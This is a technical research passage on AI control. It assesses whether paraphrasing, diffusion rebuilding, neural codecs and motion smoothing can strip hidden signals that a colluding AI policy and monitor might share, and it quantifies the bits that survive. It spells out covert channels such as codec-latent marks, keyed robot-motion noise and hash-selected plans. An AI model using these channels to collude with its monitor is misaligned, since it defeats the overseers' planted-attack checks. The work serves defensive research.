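Since Harel-Canada and colleagues couldn't compute *g*, they tested whether the starting text could still be identified after a walk. They took two answers to the same prompt, rewrote one of them in many steps, and asked Llama 3.1 which of the two the result came from. If the walks had mixed completely, the model would have been right half the time. The walks ranged from 100 steps for whole-document rewrites to 1,000 steps for single-word changes.

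Llama was asked twice in each of 4,555 trials and answered correctly both times in 98.8% of them. In the other 53, it gave one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o resolved all but four of those, and o3-mini-high resolved the rest. Passing only the unsettled cases to stronger models inflates the final figure of 100%, but Llama's own 98.8% is already far above chance.

These walks clearly had not mixed, but a hidden mark still might not have survived them. If one starting text were a news article about a flood and the other about an election, someone could replace every word that has a synonym and any reader would still know which article it was. The classifier also had both starting texts to compare, while a colluding monitor sees only the rewritten text.

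Paraphrasing can hide a watermark from its detector while leaving the text similar to the original. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports a later experiment with a different watermark, in which a second model paraphrased watermarked texts once. The detector then caught only 34.9% of the texts written by one model and 57.0% of those written by another. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1, the paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt. A classifier could probably have traced the paraphrases back easily, even where the detector found nothing.

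The walk in the theorem preserves quality but not meaning, so it is meant to lose the content too. If the prompt asked for an essay, any essay that would get the same grade will do. A monitor needs a rewrite that also keeps the meaning. If a payroll program secretly sends money to an outside account, the walk may end at an equally good program without the secret payment, and the monitor would judge the wrong program. To run the rewritten program instead, the developer would need a checker that detects secret payments, and such a checker could do the monitor's job.

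If the developer rewrites only the monitor's copy, every step has to preserve what the action does. This breaks the third condition, because the walk can no longer reach programs that do something else. Even without that restriction, the acceptable texts may form separate groups that the walk cannot move between. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits. The stories in between would be incoherent, so a strict checker would reject them.

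Repeated rewriting can hide where a text started within a group of texts that can be rewritten into one another, but it can never move the text to a different group. If a policy can choose among 99 such groups that its partner can tell apart, it can send 6.6 bits that no amount of rewriting will remove. The slanted loan summaries used groups of this kind, because the rewriter had to keep their meaning and tone.

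### Repeated paraphrasing

In practice the rewriter is usually a language model, and a language model's repeated rewrites stay within a limited range of wordings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The texts soon began to alternate between two versions, each much like the one from two rounds before. Switching models or instructions between rounds did not stop this.

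If repeated rewriting turned every wording of a message into the same two versions, any mark in the wording would be lost, which would help a developer. If each wording ended in its own pair of versions, part of the mark might last indefinitely, which would get in the way. Wang and colleagues compared each text only with its own earlier versions, so their results don't show which of these happens.

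Newer measurements suggest that extra rounds of paraphrasing make marks somewhat harder to detect. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a marked text above an unmarked one, for three marks. One round of paraphrasing lowered it from at least 0.99 to between 0.87 and 0.90, and three rounds lowered it to between 0.80 and 0.87. Summarising the text and expanding it again lowered the AUC to 0.60 for one mark but left it at 0.89 for another. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), detectors found one mark in 25% of texts after one paraphrase and 12% after three, and another mark in 32% after one and 17% after three.

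Paraphrasers change some passages heavily and leave others nearly intact, according to *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026). This is one reason a watermark can survive paraphrasing, since a detector that looks at short stretches can still find it. A colluding partner could find a hidden signal in the same way.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) seems to contradict these results. A single paraphrase erased two watermarks from every text in which the detector had found them, and a third watermark from 58 of 59 such texts. But the first two were weak even before paraphrasing, since the detectors had found them in only 30% and 17% of marked texts.

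According to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic says that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, though outsiders can't yet test this on the deployed system. If the policy is a watermarked Claude model and a developer plants attacks written by a different model, a monitor with access to the watermark detector could tell the planted items from the real ones. Putting both through the same rewriter should remove most of the watermark difference.

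### Programs and safe changes

The theorem's quality checker cannot exist in general for computer programs, because Rice's theorem rules out any method that decides for every program whether it behaves as required. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using only changes that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable, deleting a comment or adding code that never runs, so nobody has to check each step.

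If every rewrite can be undone, the result of a long enough random walk provably keeps no trace of the starting program except its island, the set of programs that the rewrites can reach from it. To conclude that the watermark disappears, Zhang, Li and colleagues also have to assume that the detector's scores are distributed the same way on every island as on ordinary code. They tested this assumption on 1,620 strongly watermarked programs, with 30 walks of 100 steps from each. On 96.11% of the islands, a statistical test found no difference from unmarked code. With 30 scores per island, the test would detect a strong remaining signal but could miss a faint one.

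In practice, four ordinary obfuscators (tools that make code hard to read without changing what it does) reduced detection to about chance. Only nine of 1,280 results had an AUC outside 0.4 to 0.6. Three of the tools left the programs' test results unchanged, and the fourth broke 0.21% of the programs that had passed their tests.

This is the best evidence that rewriting can remove a mark while keeping an action's function, but it covers only watermarks in short runs of neighbouring tokens. Renaming variables would not remove a signal that a policy sends through its choice of algorithm. Obfuscated code is also harder for an honest monitor to read, so a developer would want safe changes that keep the program legible, such as giving all variables plain, uniform names.

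### Where nobody can check the result

Outside software, safe changes are harder to find, so the developer again needs a checker. Without one, the chance of breaking an output grows with each change. If each change has a 99% chance of preserving the output's function, only 37% of outputs still work after 100 changes, and about one in 23,000 after 1,000.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues used a model trained on people's preferences as their checker when they removed two image watermarks. Such a checker judges whether a picture looks good and suits the prompt, so it might well approve a photograph of a bridge even if the rewriting had smoothed away a hairline crack. *BrushOff* (2026) reports that a watermark that resists one way of rebuilding an image can fail under another. In *MarkNull* (2026), one simple method left 80% of hidden bits readable, while a newer one left 53%, which is close to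 guessing.

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes an experiment in repeated rewriting with no checker. One model described a picture, another drew a new picture from the description, and the cycle repeated 100 times. All 700 runs drifted to about a dozen stock motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and grand interiors. In one run, a prime minister reading strategy documents turned into a luxurious red room. The rewriting had surely removed most of the original picture's hidden detail, along with everything a monitor would have needed to see.

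For a machine's movement, the checker would be a simulator that replays the altered motion. It would have to check the whole path, because a motion that brings the cup to the table may still hit someone's hand on the way. Checking whether the two versions do the same thing is easier than judging whether the original movement was a good idea, so a trusted system that is too weak to act as the monitor might manage it.

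For a new drug or material, often only a laboratory test can show whether an altered design still works. If half of all proposed changes are acceptable, a walk of 1,000 accepted changes would take about 2,000 tests, or about five and a half years for a single design at one test a day.

The theorem does not settle whether a mark survives in such cases. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues point out that a task with only one acceptable output leaves no room for a watermark either. The danger is in tasks with many good outputs that only the policy can recognise. A policy that knows a hundred working designs can signal by choosing one of them, and a developer who can't tell which variations work can't safely change the design.

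## Images and speech rebuilt by generative models

A developer can re-encode a picture or speech recording by having a generative model rebuild all of it from a noisy or compressed version of the original. Text can be re-encoded by swapping synonyms or reordering sentences, but those methods don't work on pictures or recordings. Diffusion models can rebuild pictures, and neural codecs can rebuild speech.

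Most of the evidence on how well rebuilding images and speech removes hidden signals comes from research on watermarks and on steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking files. The sender and the reader in these studies cooperate by design, as in the loan experiment, so the studies don't measure collusion. They show how much a policy and a monitor could get past a re-encoder if they already shared a key.

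### Adding noise, then reconstructing

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. To use one as a re-encoder, the developer first mixes noise into the picture:

noisy picture = √*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The picture is unchanged at *a* = 1 and is pure noise at *a* = 0. The model then estimates the noise and subtracts it. Where the noise has hidden detail, the model fills in what usually appears in such pictures. For example, the rebuilt picture of a face still shows a face, but the model has made up the pores.

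The noise alone limits what a faint signal can carry, because the model never sees the clean original. Suppose the policy hides a signal by changing each of *n* colour values by about *d*, on a scale from −1 to 1. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the noisy picture holds at most

*n* × *d*² × *a*/(1 − *a*) ÷ (2 ln 2) bits

of that signal. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If the policy shifts each by one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which no viewer would notice, at most 8.7 bits survive at *a* = 0.5. That is slightly more than the 6.6 bits that 99 planted attacks per real one can offset, and lowering *a* to 0.43 brings it under.

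No partner can exceed this limit as long as the noise is fresh each time. But the limit grows with the size of the picture. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels it is about 140 bits, and the developer would have to lower *a* to about 0.05, where the model invents most of the picture. The formula also doesn't help against large changes. Moving an object across the picture changes thousands of values by a large amount, and the reconstruction is supposed to keep objects where they are.

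### DM-SUDS and the older filters

Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2024) ran an early test of the method in *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*. They hid 1,000 pictures inside others from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, using three hiding methods. The first overwrote the least significant bits of each colour value. The second used a neural network to fit the secret to its cover picture, and the third used one to produce a secret that could go into any cover. Their system, DM-SUDS, added noise up to step 500 of 1,000, where *a* is about one half, and then reconstructed the picture with a public diffusion model that had not been trained on any of the hiding methods.

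They measured the damage to the picture in four ways: mean squared error, PSNR (the same error on a logarithmic scale), SSIM (which compares local structure) and NCC (a correlation that is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones). They applied the same measures to whatever secret the reader could still recover. They counted a cleaning as successful if the NCC was at least 0.95 for the picture and at most 0.30 for the secret.

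| Cleaning method (NCC of picture / of secret) | Least significant bits | Network fitted to the cover | Network for any cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.39 |
| Noise in the frequency components | 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.82 |
| SUDS, the group's earlier neural network | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.94 / 0.04 |
| DM-SUDS | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.04 |

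Only DM-SUDS met both conditions for all three hiding methods. It also met them on larger photographs from ImageNet, though one hiding method, designed to survive JPEG compression, scored exactly at the limit of 0.30. The results depended on how much noise was added. At step 25 a hidden boat was still visible in the recovered secret, and at step 1,000 the cleaned picture was blurry. Fewer than half of the noise settings met both conditions. Running the denoiser without adding noise first worked much less well, so most of the removal comes from the added noise.

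An NCC of 0.30 is a sensible limit if the danger is that someone receives the hidden picture, but a colluding monitor needs far less than a picture. The formula above gives a better idea of how many bits could get through. The network that fitted secrets to their covers changed the colour values by about 11 brightness levels, which allows at most about 15 bits to survive the noise. The limit is about 5 bits for the least-significant-bit method and about 3 for the third method, both low enough for planted attacks to offset. These pictures are tiny, however, and the same changes in a full-size photograph would leave room for many more bits.

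### A successor for generated pictures

A policy that generates pictures can hide a message in them without altering an existing picture. In a method called Pulsar, a key selects some of the random noise that a diffusion model uses to draw the picture, and an error-correcting code repairs moderate damage to the message. Frants and Agaian tested defences on 64 such pictures, each 256 by 256 pixels with 8,192 hidden bytes (*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, 2025).

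ADS is designed to be fast enough for a network gateway, so it adds only a trace of noise and reconstructs the picture in a single step. That alone left 92% of the pictures decodable, so before reconstructing, ADS also shifts the noisy picture in the direction that most disrupts the diffusion model's reconstruction. A variant shifts the three colours of each pixel together, which avoids coloured speckle.

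Frants and Agaian counted decoding as successful if no more than 48% of the bits were wrong. A file with that many errors is useless as malware, but a yes-or-no answer repeated 65,536 times would still be easy to read. The last column below therefore applies the formula for partly legible marks from the loan summaries to all 65,536 bits, assuming that errors fall at random and that guessing would be right half the time.

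| Treatment | Decoding failed | Bits wrong | Visible change (LPIPS, 0 = none) | Bits that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion | 7.8% | 46.98% | 0.0008 | 172 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.1% | 48.52% | 0.0028 | 41 |
| ADS, colours together | 98.4% | 48.57% | 0.0022 | 39 |
| Strong blur | 100% | 49.02% | 0.2606 | 18 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 49.29% | 0.0126 | 10 |
| ADS, basic version | 100% | 49.46% | 0.0048 | 5.5 |

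Four of these treatments are about equally good by the published criterion. But the number of bits left matters more to a developer worried about collusion, and only the basic version of ADS leaves fewer than 6.6, though not by much. The variant with better colours leaves several times as many. The test also favoured the defence because ADS used the same diffusion model as the sender, whereas a policy could well use a model that the developer doesn't have.

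### What a redrawing keeps

More thorough redrawing removes more. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) reports that diffusion regeneration cut successful decoding to under 25% for all three watermarks tested, far below what JPEG compression, cropping or noise achieved. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025) gives the reason as an inequality. Let *M* be the hidden message, *Y* the content that the redrawing preserves, and *X* the new picture. Then

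information in *X* about *M* ≤ information in *Y* about *M*.

If a generative model draws a new picture from the content alone, a hidden message can survive only if it changed the content. Invisible watermarks don't change the content, so a complete redrawing removes them.

A policy could also put a message in the visible content of an image. Robinette and Johnson (2025), in *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation*, built a simple example in which the position of an orange box in a picture (north, east, south or west) gives the time of a meeting. They point out that such a message persists through regeneration. To remove it, they found the box, painted it out and drew a new one somewhere else. A classifier that had identified every position correctly then got every one wrong.

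If the rebuilt picture always shows the box in a wrong position, a partner who knows this can rule out the position it sees. That leaves three possibilities instead of four, which reveals 0.42 bits. Choosing among all four positions at random would reveal nothing. A more serious problem is that the rebuilt picture is false. If the photograph is meant to show where a warehouse robot put a box, an honest monitor will now check the wrong place.

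A signal can also influence the content without being an identifiable object in it. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two watermarks, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, that put a pattern into the random starting values from which a diffusion model generates a picture. The picture looks ordinary, but the mark is in the model's own representation of it. The pattern persists through the generation process, and a detector recovers it by running that process backwards.

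In all these results, a re-encoder keeps the information its representation captures and removes the rest. The clearest measurements of this come from speech.

### How a neural codec rebuilds speech

A neural codec compresses sound with neural networks in three stages. An *encoder* turns the waveform into a much shorter series of numbers. EnCodec, a widely used codec, turns three seconds of sound (72,000 samples) into 225 columns of 128 numbers. A *quantiser* then replaces each column with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of columns learned in training. Further codebooks approximate the remaining error, so each column becomes a few entry numbers, called codes. A *decoder* then generates a new waveform from the codes.

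At 6 kilobits per second, three seconds of speech must fit into 18,000 bits, compared with about 1.15 million for the same samples at 16 bits each. Training rewards the codec for sounding like the original, so it uses those bits for differences that people can hear and not for watermarks, which are designed to be inaudible.

*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how quantisation can erase a weak watermark. If a codebook contains only the values 0, 10 and 20, an original value of 11 becomes 10. A watermark that raises the 11 to 13 is lost, because 13 also becomes 10. A watermark that raises it to 16 survives, because 16 becomes 20, but the sound changes too.

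### Marks in the waveform and marks in the codec

In *NeuMark*, Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) put 16-bit messages into 2,620 recordings of read speech and passed the recordings through several codecs. WavMark and AudioSeal, two older watermarks, alter the waveform directly. NeuMark alters the representation inside a codec called SpeechTokenizer, which then decodes it into sound. The table gives the share of bits that the watermark reader got right and, in brackets, how much information that amounts to.

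| Codec | WavMark | AudioSeal | NeuMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 12 kbps | 50% (0 bits) | 88% (7.5) | 99% (14.7) |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 50% (0) | 61% (0.6) | 98% (13.7) |
| EnCodec, 3 kbps | 50% (0) | 53% (0) | 92% (9.6) |
| DAC, 24 kHz | 91% (9.0) | 85% (6.2) | 100% (16) |
| WavTokenizer | 50% (0) | 50% (0) | 54% (0.1) |

Over all six codec settings, the readers recovered 57% of WavMark's bits, 61% of AudioSeal's and 91% of NeuMark's. A second version of NeuMark, trained for better sound, reached 87%. Waveform marks sometimes survive a codec, as DAC at 24 kHz shows. WavTokenizer, which describes speech with a single codebook, left almost nothing of any mark, including those placed in a codec's representation.

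The speech whose marks survived sounded worse. On PESQ, a measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, AudioSeal scored 4.4 against the original recording and NeuMark scored 2.3, or 2.5 in its better-sounding version. Most of that loss comes from the SpeechTokenizer codec itself. When Wu and colleagues compared the better-sounding version with unmarked speech from the same codec, it scored 4.4. This matters for collusion because when a policy speaks through a codec, there is no cleaner original to compare its speech with, and the mark itself would reduce the speech quality very little.

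Training a watermark against a particular codec helps it survive that codec. Hu and colleagues used 32-bit messages and included more EnCodec in the training, which raised the share of bits recovered correctly after EnCodec from 78.8% to 97.1%. That increased the information recovered from about 8 bits to about 26. The PESQ speech-quality score fell from 3.73 to 3.43, compared with 3.63 for clean speech that had only gone through EnCodec. But when they reduced the sampling rate to 16 kHz before applying EnCodec, recovery dropped almost to chance.

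### Why the mark survives

Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger tested the mechanism directly in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026). Their watermark, DeltaMark, adds a pattern to EnCodec's 225 columns before decoding. The pattern depends only on the message, so it is the same for every recording. They decoded the marked columns into sound, encoded the sound again and measured how much of the pattern remained.

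At 24 kilobits per second, the fraction recovered was 0.458 for the learned patterns and 0.242 for random patterns of equal strength. At 6 kilobits per second, it was 0.375 and 0.158. Shuffling a learned pattern in time lowered the fraction only slightly, to 0.416 at 24 kilobits per second, but shuffling it among the 128 channels lowered it to 0.246, about the level of a random pattern. The codec evidently preserves the content of some channels better than others, and training had concentrated the mark in those channels.

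After four codec passes at 24 kilobits, the detector still found DeltaMark in 89.3% of marked clips, compared with 11.2% for AudioSeal. A version of DeltaMark trained without codec attacks did nearly as well, at 87.0%. Recovery of the full 16-bit message fell from 84% after one pass to 25% after four, but a monitor that only checks whether an item is real doesn't need the full message.

The detector also raised false alarms on 2.8% of unmarked clips after four passes. A detection is therefore about 32 times as likely for a marked clip as for an unmarked one, which gives 5 bits of evidence. That is below the 6.6-bit threshold for one three-second clip, but two detections in a row would exceed it if the errors are independent.

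DeltaMark's fixed pattern is also a weakness. Brulec and colleagues note that an adversary could estimate and remove it, because every recording with the same message carries the same pattern. A developer could try this against a policy that reuses one pattern, by averaging the encoded columns of many recordings so that the speech cancels out and the pattern remains. This would fail against a policy that varied its pattern with a key or with the content.

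### When everyone uses the same representation

DeltaMark's watermark and the attack on it both used EnCodec, which Brulec and colleagues call a favourable case for the watermark. The same overlap could easily arise in monitoring, because several speech generators produce codec representations and decode them into sound, and the number of good public codecs is limited. If the developer re-encodes speech with the codec that the policy uses to generate it, the second pass will tend to preserve the distinctions that the policy used to build the speech, and the policy can hide its signal in them. The same applies to a picture generator and an image re-encoder that share an encoder.

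If the monitor also shares the representation, it is well placed to read whatever survives re-encoding. This helps honest and colluding monitors alike, since the re-encoder keeps the features they rely on. If the policy and monitor are copies of one model, the policy can use its own perception to judge what the monitor will notice. Nobody has tested this arrangement with a real policy and monitor, so how far they could exploit it is unknown.

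Using a re-encoder from another family is the obvious precaution, but it only works sometimes. Of two codecs that were not used in training, TiCodec reduced detection of DeltaMark to 6.9%, while DAC left between 96.5% and 99.5% of marks detectable. Two codecs that learn to preserve what people hear may preserve much the same things. A developer would have to measure this for each candidate, for instance by adding patterns in the policy's representation and checking how many survive re-encoding.

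Stronger compression helps only when it is extreme. The codes are like the form in the loan example, but far larger. Even at 3 kilobits per second, a three-second clip has room for 9,000 bits. If the monitor needs only the words, the developer could do better by giving it a transcript, which removes the voice and leaves only the problem of hidden signals in text. A transcript isn't enough when the monitor also needs the voice, for example to judge whether a caller is being threatened.

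### Small print and small spots

The same rule determines what information an honest monitor loses. If a policy fills in payment forms on a computer and the monitor checks screenshots, the evidence of a fraudulent transfer might be one account number in small print.

*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much lettering survives when image models only encode and decode a picture, without adding noise. It used 6,000 pictures containing 76,126 words that a text recogniser could read beforehand. The table shows how many of the smallest words the recogniser could still read exactly afterwards.

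| Encoder | Pictures at 256 × 256 | Pictures at 1,024 × 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 86% | 95% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 51% | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 36% | 75% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 7% | 31% |
| LlamaGen (16-fold reduction) | 0.2% | 3% |

With Stable Diffusion XL, the monitor would be unable to read more than two thirds of the small words even at the higher resolution. FLUX preserves the account number much better. It probably also preserves more of a hidden signal, since fine strokes and hidden marks both depend on how much fine detail the model keeps, but these tests measured only the lettering.

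Some re-encoders do much better on clean documents. In *VTBench*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025) rendered 100 research abstracts in small type and found character error rates of 0.2% for FLUX and 95% for one version of LlamaGen. They also asked GPT-4o to recreate each image exactly. It got about 2% of the characters wrong on film posters and 49% on the abstracts. An honest monitor can at least tell that something is missing from a blurred account number, but a sharp, wrong number can make a correct payment look fraudulent or a fraudulent payment look correct.

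Rebuilding an image can change other details besides lettering, though lost lettering is the easiest to count. Lin and colleagues saw red crosses on ambulances blur or disappear, and in one example in *Vanishing Watermarks*, parked cars came back with slightly different colours and reflections. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) recommends against using diffusion as the main way of removing a watermark when the picture has to stay close to the original, because strong diffusion also changes details that were never part of the mark. Its own method separates a picture's structure from the leftover detail and suppresses that detail. This is safer for the structure, but an account number in small print may well be treated as leftover detail and suppressed too.

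General quality scores can hide such losses. In the *TokBench* results at the lower resolution, an encoder called UniTok kept twice as many small words readable as Stable Diffusion XL, yet scored worse on PSNR and SSIM. Suppose a medical scan of 512 by 512 pixels contains a suspicious spot of 4 by 4 pixels that is 50 brightness levels lighter than the tissue around it. A re-encoder that erased the spot and changed nothing else would score a PSNR of 56 decibels, which is better than the average for any re-encoder in these studies. A re-encoder trained mainly on healthy scans would also tend to draw healthy tissue in place of the spot.

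A program can redraw the screenshot in one plain font, using the text and buttons from the page itself. This keeps every digit of the account number and discards the original pixels. Any signal the policy put into its choice of words or numbers remains, but the measures for text apply to that. A scan can't be redrawn this way because it has no such list of contents. The developer has to show the monitor the original pixels, at least around anything suspicious, and rely on planted attacks to offset whatever those pixels carry.

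## Robot motion as a carrier of messages

Many robot policies add a little randomness to every command, which helps them explore during training and seldom spoils the task. In *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*, Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026) replaced this randomness with noise that depends on a secret key, so that anyone with the key can read a message from the robot's movement. They intend the method for honest uses, such as letting a safety auditor find out from ordinary video who operates a robot or where it is heading.

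A policy and a monitor with a shared key could use the same method. The experiments don't show that they could do so without other software, because one program added the signal to the robot's commands and another read it. Unless both could run code, the policy would have to produce such noise itself and the monitor would have to recognise it.

### How a wobble becomes a symbol

Suppose the robot sends a 3-bit message identifying which of eight goals it is heading for. The key generates eight sequences of noise, one for each goal. Each sequence has most of its energy in one frequency band, which was 0.5 to 5 cycles per second in two of the tasks. For the next few seconds, the sequence for the robot's goal replaces the usual noise in its commands. At any single moment the noise has the same spread as before, and only its pattern over time differs.

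The receiver doesn't see the commands, only the movement that results. A program estimates the robot's velocity from the recording, regenerates all eight sequences and picks the one that matches best. It measures the match by *coherency*, which works like a correlation calculated separately at each frequency. If *S* is the power of the signal at some frequency divided by the power of everything else there, including the robot's purposeful movement and the camera's errors, then

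coherency² = *S*/(*S* + 1).

The measure comes from *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025), whose method could only tell whether one particular signal was present. Someone reading the signal can use the measure without knowing the robot's mechanics. Inertia and friction weaken some frequencies more than others, but they weaken the signal and the purposeful movement alike, so *S* changes little.

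### Speed and the 6.6-bit limit

Chang and colleagues tested four simulated tasks and four real wheeled robots. They read the messages from video in the simulations and tracked the real robots with motion capture (a set of cameras that measures positions). The table shows message times at which the program read every message correctly. The last column shows how long 6.6 bits would take at the same rate.

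| Task | Message | Time | Time for 6.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: an agent travels to one of eight goals | 3 bits | 10.8 s | 24 s |
| Lunar Lander: a rocket lands on one of eight pads | 3 bits | 5.8 s | 13 s |
| Reacher: a two-jointed arm reaches for one of eight targets | 3 bits | 5.5 s | 12 s |
| Football: three players share one of 64 strategies | 6 bits | 51.6 s | 57 s |
| Four RoboMaster robots, each driving to one of four targets | 8 bits | 10 s | 8 s |

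In Football, an opposing team kept bumping into the players, which partly explains the slow rate. The signal had little effect on performance. It caused no measurable change in the other simulated tasks, and although the football team's scoring rate fell from 100% to 90%, ordinary noise of the same strength lowered it to 88%.

After ten seconds, the real robots had covered about a quarter of their route, and in all 20 runs the program could already identify each robot's destination. Together the robots sent 0.8 bits per second, or 0.2 bits per second each. A monitor watching all of them would therefore get 8 bits in ten seconds, more than the 6.6 bits needed for even odds that an attack is real when there are 99 planted attacks for every real one. A monitor watching only one robot would get 2 bits in that time, which would raise the chance that an attack is real from 1% to only 4%. It would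 need about 33 seconds to reach even odds.

When the program used the wrong key, or the movement contained no message, its answers were about as accurate as guesses. The odds calculation assumes the same accuracy for planted attacks.

The sender and receiver had agreed in advance on the key, the length of the message, the number of symbols and when each symbol began. Two copies of a model might settle on the same starting moment without discussion, such as when the gripper first closes. But they are much less likely to independently choose the same eight sequences of noise than to settle on a convention such as capital letters for "yes".

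Chang and colleagues also claim to hide only a message's content, not its existence. Someone with recordings of the robot's normal movement could notice extra energy in one frequency band. If the partners reuse the same sequences, several recordings of one symbol would also look suspiciously similar.

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark that is harder to notice. The policies in the study turn a list of random numbers, called the seed, into commands for each short stretch of movement. Liu and colleagues replaced some seeds with ones generated from a key. These had the same statistical distribution, and the policy spread the key's influence through the whole movement. In one set-up, they chose a threshold that only one wrong key in a thousand would reach, and the right key passed it every time with 16 recorded episodes.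 Passing this threshold gives about 10 bits of evidence. Anyone reading the mark needs the policy's own network to search for seeds that could have produced the movement. A monitor that is a copy of the policy contains this network, though it may not be able to run such a search on itself.

### A message in the choice of path

An earlier experiment, reported in *Cyber-Physical Steganography in Robotic Motion Control* (Chang, Lin and Echizen, 2025), sent messages through the movements of a simulated robot arm without changing the robot's software. The sender placed coloured shapes near the arm, which slightly changed how it picked up a can or closed a drawer. The receiver applied a keyed hash to the log of the arm's movements. This function turns the log into a symbol and gives an unrelated result if anything in the log changes. The sender tried random shapes in a simulator until it had found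 an arrangement for every symbol, which took about 22 tries on average for eight symbols. Each movement carried between 1 and 3 bits, whereas the four real robots sent 8 bits in ten seconds. The study used no real robots, and it left the handling of errors in the log for later work.

A policy could do this without coloured shapes by planning the same task repeatedly with small variations and executing the first plan whose hash has the agreed value. Matching a 6.6-bit pattern would take 99 plans on average. The movement would contain no added noise for an overseer to find.

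However, a little random noise in the log destroys such a message by changing the hash completely. Rounding the numbers is a weaker defence, because partners who know about the rounding can hash the rounded log.

### Adding noise and smoothing

The signal in the wobble is more robust. Chang and colleagues tried to remove it in the Discovery task, using 3-bit messages that lasted 12 seconds each. They either added ordinary noise to the commands or filtered out the signal's frequency band, which requires knowing the band. For the third column of the table, suppose the reader picks the right symbol with probability *a* and otherwise picks any of the other seven equally often. Each message then gives it

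3 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/7) bits.

| Change to the commands | Messages read correctly | Bits left | Increase in distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Noise 0.8 times as strong as the signal | 98.5% | 2.8 | 0.0% |
| Noise 1.7 times as strong | 67% | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| Noise 3.3 times as strong | 24.5% | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Noise 5 times as strong | 16.5% | 0.01 | 0.5% |
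| Gentle filter | 22.5% | 0.06 | 4.3% |
| Steeper filter | 12.3% | 0 | 12.2% |

The noise has to be stronger than the signal because the noise spreads over all frequencies, while the signal occupies only about a fifth of the range. But even at 0.08 bits per message, partners could collect 6.6 bits in about 17 minutes, and a warehouse robot may work all day. The developer would therefore also have to limit how much movement the monitor sees for each verdict.

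Noise does little harm to performance in Discovery because the errors average out on the way to the goal. In Lunar Lander, noise 0.8 times as strong as the signal left every message readable but reduced successful landings from 79.2% to 6.8%. In such tasks, the developer could add noise only to the monitor's copy of the motion, but heavy noise could make a safe pass look like a near miss, or a near miss look like a safe pass.

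Smoothing the monitor's copy with a moving average leaves *S* and the coherency unchanged, because it weakens the signal and everything else at the same frequency by the same factor. The filters in the table worked because they changed the commands before the robot moved, and noise from movement and tracking then masked what remained of the signal. A developer who smooths a finished recording would have to add noise afterwards to get a similar effect.

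Liu and colleagues also smoothed the commands before execution, and the results differed greatly between two policies. The policy π0.5 turns camera images directly into movements. On single-arm tasks, with false alarms held to 1%, the strongest smoothing cut detection of the mark over 16 episodes from 100% to 2%, and the robot still completed about 95% of its tasks. With more moderate smoothing, detection was 69% over 16 episodes and 100% over 64. For LingBot-VA, which first predicts how the scene will change, none of the smoothing or noise affected detection over 16 episodes. Delaying the commands did not reliably prevent detection for either policy, since the mark's reader can try different time shifts.

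Strong smoothing can also remove the signs an honest monitor needs to predict failure. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ActProbe* that robots about to fail often revise their plans from one moment to the next and make oversized corrections. Using only these two signs from the first quarter of each attempt, their detector rated a failing attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one in 70 to 83% of comparisons. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses the same kind of inconsistency and gives it more weight when the robot moves slowly, because precise work tolerates less error. Smoothing shrinks the differences between successive commands that these detectors rely on, but nobody has measured how well they work on smoothed movement.

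Smoothing distorts brief events most. If an arm swerves to within two centimetres of a worker's hand and back, smoothing can turn this into a straight pass at a safe distance. A gripper that squeezes with 200 newtons for a tenth of a second shows up as 20 newtons in a one-second average. If the robot executes the original movement, the arm still comes within two centimetres of the hand and the gripper still squeezes the object with 200 newtons.

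### Replanning the path

A trusted planner could instead compute its own path from the policy's goal and a map of the obstacles. The new path would not contain the original wobble. None of these studies tested replanning.

The closest measurement is an imitation test by Liu and colleagues, who trained new policies on the movements of marked policies, then ran the new policies with fresh randomness. The mark could be detected no better than chance. They also tried a cruder mark, in which the robot's current state selected one of a few fixed biases. This mark often survived (AUC between 0.74 and 0.87) because the same bias recurred whenever the robot was in the same state, so the new policy learned it as part of the task.

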